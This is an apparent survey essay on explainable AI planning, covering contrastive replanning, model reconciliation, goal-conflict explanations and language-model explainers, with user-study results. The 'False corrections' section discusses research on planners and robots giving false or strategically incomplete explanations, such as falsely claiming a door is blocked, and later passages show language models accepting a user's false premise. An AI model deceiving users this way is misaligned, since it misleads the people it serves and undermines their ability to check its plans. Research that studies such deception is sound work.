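Sometimes the new plan makes the reason obvious. In the warehouse, Tom makes one last trip from shelf 1 to shelf 2 after setting up every shelf that the deliveries need. Forbidding the trip lengthens the plan to about 23.5 minutes, because Tom then blocks shelf 1 and Jerry can't deliver there. But in the corridor, an operator who sees costs of "20 against 16" knows that letting robot 1 go first is worse, but not that the urgent parcel is the reason.

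WHY-Plan, which Sado and colleagues group with XAI-Plan, runs in the robot controller SemaFORR and explains a navigation plan by contrasting it with one that serves a different objective. This suits disagreements about what makes a route good. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the comparison itself. Its program records each plan's cost, expected duration and number of tasks, applies logical rules to decide which plan is better, and describes the differences in text. On several planning domains, it produced shorter narratives than an earlier algorithm, mainly by leaving out what the two plans had in common. The evaluation measured the narratives themselves but not their effect on readers.

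### Do people ask these questions, and do the answers help?

Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and the researchers classed 151 as contrastive questions about particular decisions. The participants already knew the planning model, so they had little reason to ask what the robots could do. Their questions therefore need not contradict the household-robot study, in which people asked mostly about execution and abilities.

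The count also depends on a generous reading of the questions. The largest category contains 75 questions about why an action is in the plan "rather than not being used". If people didn't mention an alternative, the contrast comes from the classification, and some of them may have wanted only a causal link.

In a second study, 20 volunteers questioned the warehouse plan until they were satisfied or no longer found the system useful. Ten saw the two plans with highlighted differences and costs. The other ten saw the new plan next to the original without highlighting. The first group gave a median satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the second, and asked more questions (an average of 5.1, compared with 3.7).

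The study is limited evidence for contrastive explanation because it tested how to present the comparison, and both groups got contrastive plans. It also measured people's satisfaction, not whether they could predict or improve a plan. The reported p-value is about 0.0000001, but the reported t-value of 5.57 would give roughly 0.00003 with one score for each of the 20 people. The test therefore seems to have treated each person's several answers as independent, which overstates the certainty.

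Participants liked comparing plans, but several wanted the system to explain the rules behind the plan or the logic behind a particular action. One wanted the explanation as a sentence. A second plan shows what would happen under the alternative, but the user still has to work out why.

### Faithful to the task, but not necessarily to the search

Researchers disagree about what to call these methods. Sado and colleagues call explainable plan models both transparent and post-hoc. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) lists Krarup and colleagues' method among those that answer counterfactual questions, and describes such answers as post-hoc.

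Krarup and colleagues' method is post-hoc with respect to the planner's search. They acknowledge that their explanations cannot directly address questions about the planning process, because the compilation is independent of the planner.

But the label understates how closely the answer is tied to the model. Replanning uses the planner's own figures for the cost of the detour, whereas a surrogate fitted to the robot's behaviour could get that cost wrong. The model can be inspected even if the planner is a black box. The explanation is therefore faithful to the task, meaning that it accurately reports what the model permits and what each option costs, but not necessarily to the search. That is usually enough for an operator deciding whether to approve the plan, but an engineer trying to find out why the planner keeps missing good plans also needs to know how it searched.

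Refinement-based planning gives the engineer that information. The planner starts with an incomplete plan, looks for a flaw, such as an unmet precondition, and tries modifications to repair it. The user can trace a decision back through the planner's record to the relevant flaws and modifications. In the corridor, the flaw might be that both robots enter at minute 0. The record would show whether the planner compared both orders or kept the first one that worked. However, Borgo and colleagues doubt that users benefit from seeing the algorithm's steps or the scores it gave to different states.

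An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, use the planner's search to answer questions about the task. The planner runs Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that simulates many possible futures, mostly along promising branches, and stores them in a tree. In their application, the algorithm assigns each new passenger to one of several vehicles, and a dispatcher asks about the choice by filling in a template.

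The program translates the question into a logical formula and checks it against the tree. For "Will the passenger be picked up on time?", the formula is AG(t_est ≤ t_p + t_a), where t_est is the estimated pickup time, t_p is the requested time and t_a is the permitted margin. "A" means "on every branch" and "G" means "at every future state". The program also counts the violations and measures how serious they are. In one sample answer about a drop-off, the algorithm simulated about 150 futures, and the passenger arrived late in about 10% of them, by 19 to 27 minutes, because the vehicle had about four other stops to make first.

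If the dispatcher asks why a different vehicle didn't get the passenger, the program first checks for broken constraints, such as too many people on board, and then for delays. These answers come from the tree that the algorithm used to decide, so they reflect the original search more faithfully than a new plan would. The percentages should still be interpreted with some care, because the search visits promising branches more often and its simulations aren't a neutral sample of what could happen.

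If the algorithm barely explored the alternative, though, the tree holds little information about it, so the program extends the search from that point. The resulting answer may be a better guide to whether the alternative is any good, but it is a reconstruction, because it includes futures that the algorithm had not examined when it made its choice.

An and colleagues asked 82 people to rate explanations in five routing scenarios. Participants rated the text explanations above both a map and a picture of the search tree for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging reliability. They also rated how well each type of answer conveyed the planner's accuracy. The answers that needed extra search, which were the least faithful, scored 4.08 out of 5, against 3.98 and 3.96 for the others. These results are all ratings, and the survey did not test whether the explanations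 improved anyone's dispatching decisions.

### Suboptimal plans and searches that run out of time

With an optimal planner, no alternative can cost less than the original plan, because every plan for the restricted model is also a plan for the original model. Replanning only measures how much worse the alternative is. Most planners for large problems aren't optimal, so the comparison is less conclusive. If such a planner finds an alternative with a cost of 20, the best alternative costs at most 20, but the planner may have missed a lower-cost one.

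Suppose a fast planner had made robot 2 wait, at a cost of 20, and the operator asks why robot 1 doesn't wait instead. If replanning finds the plan that costs 16, the question has led to a better plan. But the planner might keep robot 1 waiting until minute 4 and needlessly send robot 2 round the detour, in a plan that costs 26. The operator would then compare two correct costs, 20 and 26, and wrongly conclude that it is better for robot 2 to wait.

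Asking questions about a plan can lead to a better one. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 benchmark problems, which involved scheduling a space-station crew, moving and stacking crates, and running elevators. The planner usually had three minutes for each question. For the harder problems, many of the constrained plans were better than the originals. The largest improvement cut about 85 time units from a plan of 256. A constraint can help a planner by ruling out a part of the search space where it was wasting time. An expert who suspects a particular weakness might do better than these random questions did.

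Replanning was also generally quick. For each problem, the median replanning time was less than four seconds longer than the time needed to find the original plan. In a separate test, the researchers added up to 12 constraints, one after another, to each of 30 problems. The planner could still solve 20 of the problems with all 12 constraints in place.

However, the planner failed to answer 86 of the 840 questions in time. Questions about removing an action caused 30 of these failures, a quarter of all the questions of that type. A timeout may mean that no plan works without the action, or only that the planner needed more time. The researchers could not tell which, if any, of the 86 problems were unsolvable. An interface that reports "no plan found" should therefore make clear that a plan may still exist.

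This matters even more in hybrid domains, where discrete actions such as "start the engine" combine with continuous change such as acceleration. No algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists in such a domain. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies the same method of changing the model and replanning, with two additions. The first addresses weak comparisons by repeatedly tightening the limit on a measure such as the plan's duration and replanning, to find a better version of the user's alternative. In the corridor, the program could reject the plan with a cost of 26 and search for one with a lower cost.

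The second addresses failed searches. When the planner finds no plan, a separate analysis checks whether any permitted behaviour can reach the goal within a set bound. If none can, the system can report that no plan exists within that bound, but explaining why is a separate problem. Sarwar evaluated the quality of the contrastive plans and timed a tool with two planners on seven types of question, in domains that included driving a car and running a generator. These evaluations concern the computation, so they don't show whether users understand the answers.

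### Several robots and a faulty model

An answer that is faithful to the model repeats the model's mistakes. Suppose someone has entered 9 minutes for a detour that really takes 7. The planner will report a total of 17 for the detour and 16 for waiting, and so keep robot 1 waiting, although the correct total for the detour is 15. A user can't notice the error from the totals alone, but might if the answer also shows "detour: 9 minutes".

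Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CE-MRS*, tested this kind of disclosure with teams of robots. Their system plans which robot does which task, in what order, and along what route. When a user asks why a particular robot doesn't have a particular task, the system changes the assignment, works out a new schedule and routes, and compares the result with the original plan. If the new assignment is impossible, it reports the cause, such as a missing ability. Otherwise it reports the changes in assignment and any sufficiently large differences in timing, along with the robots' abilities, the tasks' requirements and, where relevant, the robots' speeds.

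The researchers gave 22 participants six search-and-rescue scenarios, each with four robots and seven tasks. Four of the scenarios had five errors planted in the problem description, and participants had to find and correct them. For example, one explanation attributed a large difference in time to the ambulance's speed of 40 metres per second, when the correct speed was 8. Half of the participants used CE-MRS, and the other half used an earlier contrastive method that showed a table of how the robots' task times would change.

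The CE-MRS group corrected 62.7% of the errors, against 29.5% for the other group, and made far fewer unnecessary changes (1.3 on average, against 5.2). These results are stronger evidence than a satisfaction rating, because they measure what people could do with the explanations. But CE-MRS also displayed the abilities and requirements where many of the errors were, while the earlier method couldn't run on some alternatives that the errors had made impossible. Much of the benefit may have come from showing people the relevant inputs.

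Participants were also poor at judging whether they had fixed every error. Before seeing any explanations, the CE-MRS group judged correctly whether the original solution was sound 77.3% of the time. With the better explanations, this group then fixed most of the errors in the problem description, but judged correctly whether any remained only 18.2% of the time. The other group did about as badly, at 22.7%. The second judgement is harder than the first, since a single remaining error makes the description wrong.

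## What if the user misunderstands the task?

The participants who used CE-MRS were looking for mistakes in the planner's problem description. In many disagreements about a plan, though, the planner's description is correct and the user is mistaken. An operator who thinks the corridor has two lanes will see no reason for robot 1 to stop, and comparing plan costs won't help until they learn that only one robot fits.

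*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an explanation should correct such misunderstandings. Model reconciliation uses two planning models, the planner's Mᴿ and the user's Mᴴ, which can differ in their starting facts, their goals, and the preconditions, effects and costs of their actions. The planner's plan π is optimal in Mᴿ but looks suboptimal or even impossible in Mᴴ. An explanation is a set of corrections to Mᴴ, each consistent with Mᴿ, that makes π look better to the user. Model reconciliation changes the user's model and leaves the planner's alone, whereas contrastive replanning adds the user's alternative to the planner's model as a constraint.

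Suppose the operator thinks the corridor has two lanes, because their model lacks the precondition that it must be free before a robot enters. They also don't know that robot 2's parcel is urgent, so they give both robots' minutes equal weight. The table shows the total weighted minutes for three plans in the operator's model after different corrections. Sending either robot round the detour never gives the lowest total.

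| Corrections | Both cross at once | Robot 1 waits | Robot 2 waits | Is it optimal for robot 1 to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 12 | No |
| The parcel is urgent | 12 | 16 | 20 | No |
| The corridor has one lane | Impossible | 12 | 12 | Yes, tied |
| Both facts | Impossible | 16 | 20 | Yes |

Telling the operator only about the parcel doesn't help, because making robot 1 wait still costs 4 more than letting both robots cross. Telling them about the single lane is enough by itself, because it rules out the plan they expected.

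### Complete, minimal and monotonic explanations

Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if no plan has a lower cost than π in M̂, the user's model after the corrections. This means C(π, M̂) = C*(M̂), where C(π, M̂) is the cost of π in that model and C*(M̂) is the lowest cost of any plan. A minimally complete explanation is a complete one with the fewest corrections. In the corridor, it consists of the single-lane fact. Since the definition allows other plans to tie with π, the operator can still ask why robot 1 waits instead of robot 2, and the explanation omits the fact that answers this question.

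A complete explanation can stop working when the user learns something else. A monotonic explanation keeps π optimal no matter which of the remaining differences the user learns about later. The single-lane fact is a monotonic explanation because waiting is still optimal for robot 1 after the operator learns about the parcel.

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the difference with Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot's plan for carrying a block has no separate step for the torso. The user knows none of this and expects the robot to pick up the block and drive off.

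| Type of explanation | What it contains | For the Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the two models | Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso |
| Plan patch | Every difference in the actions that the plan uses | The same three facts |
| Minimally complete | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal | Moving requires a tucked arm |
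| Minimally monotonic | The fewest corrections that keep the plan optimal whatever the user learns later | Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it |

The minimally complete explanation works until the user finds out that the torso must be low as well. The plan then looks wrong again, because the user thinks lowering the torso takes an extra step. A plan patch can miss the decisive fact, because that fact may concern an action outside the plan. For example, an operator who thought the detour took 5 minutes would need to hear about the detour, which the plan doesn't use.

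### Searching through the differences

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program writes both models as lists of statements, such as "entering the corridor requires it to be free". It then searches the models that lie between them:

1. Start with the user's model and no corrections.
2. Take the untested model with the fewest corrections and find its cheapest plan.
3. If π costs no more than that plan, return the corrections.
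4. Otherwise, create new models by making one further correction in each. A correction adds a statement from the planner's model or removes one that the planner's model lacks. Go back to step 2.

In the corridor example, the search first tests the operator's own model, where the costs are 12 and 8, and then models with one correction. It stops when it reaches the correction with the single-lane fact. To save time, the program tries corrections that concern actions in π or in the user's expected plan before it tries others.

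The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts from the planner's model and undoes corrections. It looks for the largest set of facts that can safely be left out, and the remaining facts form the explanation. If leaving out some set of facts makes π suboptimal, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences, this reduced the number of models to expand from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

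Testing a model takes a lot of computation because it requires solving a planning problem optimally, and n differences allow up to 2ⁿ models. In another test on four block-stacking problems, the search for minimally complete explanations took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences. With ten differences, it took 48 seconds on the easiest problem and nearly two hours on each of the two hardest.

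The benefit of searching also varied by domain. Two or three corrections out of ten were enough for block stacking, and one or two for planetary rovers. For logistics problems, a complete explanation needed at least four of the five differences, so searching shortened the list by at most one. A faster version of the search replaces the optimality test with simpler checks, such as whether π works and whether every action in it has a causal link. These checks don't prove that π is optimal, and in two logistics problems the faster version returned three corrections when a complete explanation required five.

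Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, showed that the problem itself is hard. Some explanation always exists, because the program can list every difference between the user's model and its own. But deciding whether one exists with k corrections is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe is harder than NP. A program can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP problem, but checking a proposed set of corrections means showing that every plan better than the program's fails.

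*Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) reports that most programs for finding these explanations still search blindly. It translates the problem into a two-agent contest that existing planners can solve. A leader chooses the corrections and carries out the plan π in the corrected model, and a follower then tries to find a shorter plan. If the follower fails, the corrections are a valid explanation. In preliminary tests, this translation worked better than one into planning with unpredictable action outcomes.

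Sarwar questions whether explanations need optimal plans at all, and notes that no algorithm can always find one for a hybrid system.

### Testing the corrections on people

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) is an empirical study with the same main title as the 2017 paper. It used a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which a robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map, while its human commander outside has the old one.

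In one experiment, participants played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking changes on the commander's map. The researchers told 12 participants only to show that each plan was correct and optimal, and they mostly listed every difference. The researchers told another 10 to also use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. In both groups, more people thought such corrections were necessary than thought they were sufficient. Some participants also compared the plan's cost with that of an alternative.

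In another experiment, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether each of 12 plans was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, usually lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Participants who asked for an explanation mostly answered correctly, and most participants rated the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

This is better evidence than ratings alone, but after a complete explanation the correct answer was always "optimal", so anyone who simply trusted the robot would have got it right. The results are more informative for five maps on which a plan patch showed that the plan worked but not that it was the best. The researchers counted "workable" as correct for these maps, and participants mostly chose it, which suggests that they were reasoning from the map. The study had no control group without access to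 explanations, so it can't show how much the corrections improved people's judgements.

Participants also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already optimal on their own map, even though, according to the theory, they had no misunderstanding to correct. The researchers attribute these requests to a scoring system that rewarded caution and to the effort of checking a plan. The definition of completeness leaves out this effort because it assumes that users can find the best plan themselves once they have the right facts.

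A robot can also avoid explaining by doing what the user expects. In this study, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Plans that were optimal on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. In the corridor, the robots can't do what the operator expects because the operator expects both to cross at once.

### When the planner doesn't know what the user believes

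The corrections come from the planner's model, but choosing among them requires a model of the user's beliefs, which the planner doesn't need in order to act. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) assumes that an approximate user model is available and that the planner's own model is correct.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe how to explain a plan when parts of the user's model of the task are uncertain. With k uncertain parts, the user could have any of 2ᵏ models. A conformant explanation makes the plan optimal in all of them. The program needs to test only the most permissive model, where reaching the goal is easiest, and the most restrictive, where it is hardest. If the plan is optimal in the permissive model, no other model has a better one, and if it also works in the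 restrictive model, it works in all of them.

In the corridor example, the planner might not know whether the operator has heard about the single lane or the parcel. That gives four possible models of what the operator knows, and the single-lane fact is a sufficient explanation in all four. Some operators will already know this fact, so a conditional explanation first asks a question such as "Did you know that the corridor has only one lane?" If the operator says yes, the plan is already optimal in their model and the program can stop, although an operator who knew that and still asked for an explanation probably wants to hear about the parcel.

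The same technique works for several users, because a program can treat their different models as possible versions of one uncertain model. MA-RADAR, a planning assistant for teams such as fire commanders, computes an explanation for the combined model. It then shows each commander only the parts that are new to them and not private to someone else.

An earlier version, RADAR, allows for mistakes in the planner's model. In one example, it tells a commander that the fire chief needs notice before rescuers or big engines are sent out. The commander agrees about the rescuers but not about the engines, so RADAR changes its own model and plans again.

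Other methods don't use an explicit user model. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) train a program to predict which information will make a step understandable to the user. More recent work uses language models. In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025), a robot and a person correct each other in conversation, because either may have an incomplete understanding of the task. The language model interprets the conversation, but the robot's own model is still written in a formal planning language.

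*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a language model to predict how the user's model differs from the robot's, based on the user's question and the robot's data. This suits assistive robots because their users can hardly write down everything they believe about their homes. The explanations can also cover disagreements about the state of the world, such as which objects are present, even if the user isn't asking whether the plan is optimal.

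The wording of a question can reveal what the user misunderstands. "Why doesn't robot 1 use the other lane?" shows that the user thinks there are two lanes, while "Why is robot 2 more important?" suggests that they don't know about the parcel. But without an explicit model of the user, a program can't check that the plan is optimal given what the user believes after accepting the correction. If the language model guesses wrong about the misunderstanding, the user may get a true statement that doesn't answer their question.

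### Persuading without informing

After a complete explanation, the user can't think of a better plan, but they may still not understand the plan they were given. For example, an operator told only about the single lane will accept that robot 1 waits, but can't predict that robot 2 will wait when robot 1 has the urgent parcel.

A minimal explanation can also leave a harmful mistake in place. Suppose the operator also wrongly thinks the detour takes 20 minutes. The single-lane fact is still a complete and monotonic explanation, so the program doesn't mention the detour. The operator then has no reason to consider shortening the detour, which could end the wait.

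The same correction could even justify a bad plan. If a fast planner had made robot 2 wait, at a true cost of 20, an operator who learned about the single lane would calculate a tie at 12 and think that plan was optimal too. The definition excludes this case by requiring the plan to be optimal in the planner's model, but the search doesn't check this, and many practical planners don't guarantee it. If the explanation listed every difference, the operator could see that making robot 1 wait costs only 16.

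Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) defend leaving details out of explanations by noting that doctors tell patients less than they tell colleagues, and that schools teach Newtonian physics before relativity. Their experiment gives this only partial support. Participants were brief when the researchers asked them to be, but otherwise they mostly listed everything, perhaps because the maps had few differences and nobody was short of time. Equally short explanations also aren't equally useful. The survey by Chakraborti and colleagues cites a study in which users valued theoretically equivalent corrections differently. A designer could weight the search to favour some corrections, but would first have to know which facts users need.

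### False corrections

The search produces true explanations only because every correction has to agree with the planner's model. Without that rule, the search could choose any belief that made the plan look optimal. The 2017 paper acknowledges this possibility, and *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) gives an example. A rescuer takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks several passages. An honest explanation has to mention every blockage, but the rescuer could justify the route more briefly by falsely claiming that a particular door is blocked.

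The researchers asked 147 people online whether such behaviour was acceptable. One group considered a person misleading another person, a second a robot misleading a person, and a third a person misleading a robot. People tended to be either clearly for or clearly against deception. Support for the lie about the door was highest, at about 60%, when the listener was a robot. When the researchers added that the teammate was likely to find out, only the third group remained favourable.

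Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati conclude in their book, from research of this kind, that lay users seem open to deception that is certain to benefit the team. This survey only weakly supports that conclusion, because respondents approved most clearly of lying to robots.

The survey also asked about a true explanation that the rescuer had not used when planning, namely that two parts of the building weren't connected. Only 15% of the group with a human teammate objected, which suggests that most of them accepted post-hoc explanations as long as they were true. The book raises a stricter view, that an explanation could count as a lie if it presents a model the agent never used to decide. It adds that minimal explanations may be "lies by omission" when they rely on the user's false beliefs.

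Researchers in this field treat deception as an unresolved problem. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) illustrates the ethical difficulties with a personal assistant that tells its owner white lies to make them eat healthily. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues leave the moral question aside and ask whether lying would reliably benefit a team. They point out that the agent's own information may be wrong, for instance from a faulty sensor, and that people may judge a harmful lie more severely than an honest mistake. They also note that telling the truth may be computationally easier, because a program that can assert falsehoods has many more possible models to search. A user can't tell from a correction alone whether the program had to be truthful, and would need to check the correction against the planner's model or the world itself.

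## How can a planner explain that some goals conflict?

An operator who understands the corridor perfectly can still set goals that no plan can meet together, such as having both robots arrive by minute 5. In that case, the operator has no mistaken belief to correct, and contrastive replanning has no valid plan to start from. The operator has to give something up, and needs to know which goals conflict and what dropping one of them would allow.

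Planning researchers call a task oversubscribed when the planner can't achieve every goal. The standard approach is to give each goal a value and let the planner find the most valuable combination. *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations* (Schmalz, Groß and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative for people who can't set these values in advance because they don't yet understand the trade-offs. The user chooses some goals to enforce, and the planner looks for a plan that achieves them. The user then asks questions, gets lists of conflicting goals as answers, and changes the selection.

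### Conflicts and corrections

Suppose the operator has three goals: robot 1 arrives by minute 5, robot 2 arrives by minute 5, and robot 2 avoids the detour. Crossing takes 4 minutes, so whichever robot crosses second arrives at minute 8 at the earliest, and the detour takes 9 minutes. The planner can meet either deadline but not both.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses two definitions to describe conflicts between goals. Let G be the set of all goals the user wants, and τ(G) the task of achieving them.

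- **Minimal unsolvable subset (a conflict).** A set of goals C is a conflict if τ(C) has no plan, but τ(C′) has a plan for every smaller set C′ ⊂ C.
- **Minimal correction set (a correction).** A set of goals R is a correction if τ(G∖R) has a plan, but τ(G∖R′) has none for any smaller set R′ ⊂ R.

The three corridor goals are unsolvable together, but the only conflict is the pair of deadlines, which still clash if the operator allows detours. The full set of three is therefore not a minimal unsolvable subset. There are two possible corrections, each of which drops one deadline.

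A correction has to break every conflict, so it must contain at least one goal from each. Such a set is called a hitting set, and the corrections are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. For example, suppose the operator also wants robot 1 to charge for two minutes before it sets off. Robot 1 then can't arrive before minute 6, so charging conflicts with its deadline. Dropping robot 1's deadline breaks both this conflict and the one between the two robots' deadlines. If the operator insists on robot 1's deadline, the only correction is to drop robot 2's deadline and the charging.

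Conflicts and corrections are easy to mix up, since both are lists of goals. The user has to drop at least one goal from every conflict, but all the goals in one correction. An operator who misread the second correction as a conflict might cancel only the charging, and there would still be no plan.

### Answering questions from the two lists

Suppose the operator goes back to the original three goals, and the current plan makes robot 1 wait. This plan meets every goal except robot 1's deadline. The table shows how five questions would be answered under Fouilhé and colleagues' definitions. The last two questions apply if the operator enforces both deadlines and the planner finds no plan.

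| Question | Source of the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why doesn't robot 1 arrive by minute 5? | Conflicts | That conflicts with robot 2 arriving by minute 5. |
| Can robot 1 arrive by minute 5? | Conflicts | No. |
| How can robot 1 arrive by minute 5? | Corrections | Drop robot 2's deadline. |
| Why is there no plan? | Conflicts | The robots can't both arrive by minute 5. |
| How can I get a plan? | Corrections | Drop either deadline. |

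For the first question, let Q be the goals the user asks about and T the goals the current plan achieves. The program finds every conflict C within T ∪ Q, removes the goals in Q from each, and keeps the smallest remaining sets. Here, C is the pair of deadlines, and removing robot 1's deadline leaves robot 2's.

The "no" in the second row assumes that the operator won't give up anything the plan already achieves. Fouilhé and colleagues made this assumption because human planners never considered giving up those goals when they gave sample answers to such questions.

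Sometimes the program finds no conflict. If the operator had enforced only robot 1's deadline, the planner might have sent robot 2 round the detour unnecessarily. The answer to "Why does robot 2 take the detour?" would then be that it doesn't have to. This is useful to the operator, but it doesn't explain why the planner chose the detour, because goal conflicts contain no information about how the planner searched for a plan.

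The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals, and they take a long time to compute. Researchers have therefore computed them all before their user studies began, which requires a fixed list of goals. Once the program has the conflicts, it can quickly check whether a selection of goals is achievable, because a selection has a plan exactly when it contains no complete conflict. Schmalz and colleagues report that this check took a few seconds, while computing a new plan took 25 seconds on average.

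Knowing which goals conflict doesn't explain why they do. *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations* (Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann, 2022) adds the reason by finding the smallest loosening of the task's limits that would remove the conflict. In the paper's example, a Mars rover can't upload two particular samples because the upload window would have to open three time units earlier or close one later. Similarly, the corridor's operator could learn that the conflict disappears if one of the deadlines moves to minute 8. But the program considers only the kinds of change it has been set up to try, such as a larger battery or a longer time window, so it won't suggest building a second lane unless someone has included that option.

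### Do conflicts help people choose?

In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the most valuable combination of goals they could within half an hour. One hundred people worked on each of three tasks: delivering packages with limited fuel, operating a Mars rover, and fitting a family's errands and activities into an afternoon. Half of the participants could ask why the plan left out a goal or why there was no plan, and the other half couldn't ask questions.

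People with explanations achieved a higher average value throughout all three tasks. The difference was statistically significant throughout the family task and from minute 15 of the delivery task, but not in the rover task. Like the CE-MRS study, this one measured what people did with the explanations. However, the researchers excluded people who had access to explanations but never asked for one, which removed a quarter of the first-time users in that group. They couldn't exclude similarly disengaged people from the other group, so the results probably overstate the benefit somewhat.

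The researchers also asked the group without explanations what they would have liked to know. About 16% of the answers concerned dependencies between goals, which conflicts describe. Another 14% were questions about the task itself that a list of conflicts doesn't answer, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect.

Long lists of conflicts are also hard to read. Schmalz and colleagues replaced the list with a chart showing how many conflicts each goal and each pair of goals appeared in. In a study with 30 people per group, those who used the chart chose no better than those who used the list.

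### Adding a language model

Fouilhé and colleagues made the explanations conversational by placing language models between the user and the program that computes the conflicts. A question passes through four steps:

1. The user types a question or picks one that a language model has suggested.
2. A second language model identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns. If the user mentions a new goal, a third one writes it as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about when things happen.
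3. A conventional program works out the formal answer from the conflicts and corrections.
4. A fourth language model turns the formal answer into a reply, and handles follow-up questions about it.

All four are instances of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, each with different instructions. The interface also shows users its interpretation of their question so they can notice a misunderstanding.

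The researchers tested this system on 131 people with a harder version of the family task, which had 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. They showed participants the value of each goal but didn't give these values to the planner or the language models. Participants had 15 minutes to find the most valuable combination of goals they could. Sixty-six used the language-model interface, while the other 65 chose questions from a fixed set and got answers from simple templates.

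| | Language models | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value achieved (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who reached the maximum | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Mean time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Mean number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in value was not significant, so the study gives no good evidence that the language models helped people choose better. Participants did rate the language-model interface significantly higher on both questions about how helpful the explanations were. This could be due to the conversational replies, but the interface also had the advantages of suggesting questions and handling several goals at once. One popular suggested question was whether any other goals could be added, which users of the template interface had to ask one goal at a time.

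In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to achieve more (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such relationship. Fouilhé and colleagues think this suggests that people benefit from engaging with the conversational interface. Another possible explanation is that more capable participants found more to ask when they could phrase questions freely.

To test the second step, the researchers checked 100 randomly selected questions. The system had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91 of them. Most of the failures were routing errors, in which the system either requested clarification it didn't need or treated a new question as a follow-up and passed it straight to the model that writes replies, without computing a new formal answer. The system had suggested about 62% of the group's questions. Suggested questions are presumably easier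 to classify, so accuracy may be lower on questions that people write themselves.

### What the translation can lose

Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the summarised answers were correct. They instructed the language model to use only the conflicts and corrections it received, but this doesn't guarantee accurate replies. Small changes in wording can matter. In one example from their instructions, dropping the goal "Parent cooks lunch" resolves three of the five conflicts, and the sample reply says that this could resolve "some conflicts". Without the word "some", a user might drop the goal and still have no plan, because two conflicts would remain.

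Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, measured how much of a solver's explanation is lost when a language model puts it into words. Their solver explains why a schedule can't include what the user wants by finding a minimal set of constraints that can't all hold together, the same idea as a minimal unsolvable subset but applied to constraints instead of goals. They gave these sets to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When it received a plain list, it mentioned 64% of the reasons for degree plans and 69% for project schedules. When it also received a graph showing which constraints affect the same decisions, it mentioned 84% and 85%. With fewer than five reasons, the plain list was enough for complete explanations.

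Every reason in a minimal set is necessary, even though people often prefer short explanations. If the text omits one, the remaining constraints can all hold together, so they no longer show that the user's request is impossible. In one example, a student asks why an introductory programming course isn't in semester 4 of a six-semester degree. The text based on the plain list mentioned three of the eight reasons: the student can take the course only once, and it has to come before two other courses. A student could meet those requirements by taking the introductory course in semester 4 and the other two afterwards. The text left out a compulsory course that runs only in autumn and requires one of those two first, which makes semester 4 too late.

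Language models may also accept a false assumption in the question. Lera-Leri and colleagues asked a language model, without the solver's help, why the same course wasn't in semester 3. The solver had found no conflict, because semester 3 was just as good, but the model replied that putting the course there would violate the prerequisites. *Explaining decisions one conversation at a time* (2026) lists this kind of avoidance of conflict with the user among the risks of using language models to explain decisions, along with hallucination and oversimplification.

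Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024) report more encouraging results for *TRACE-cs*, a similar system for course schedules in which the user confirms that the system has understood the question before the solver runs. They judged all of its answers to 550 questions correct, compared with 54.1% for GPT-4.1 alone. However, they were evaluating their own system, and an accurate answer can still leave out a reason.

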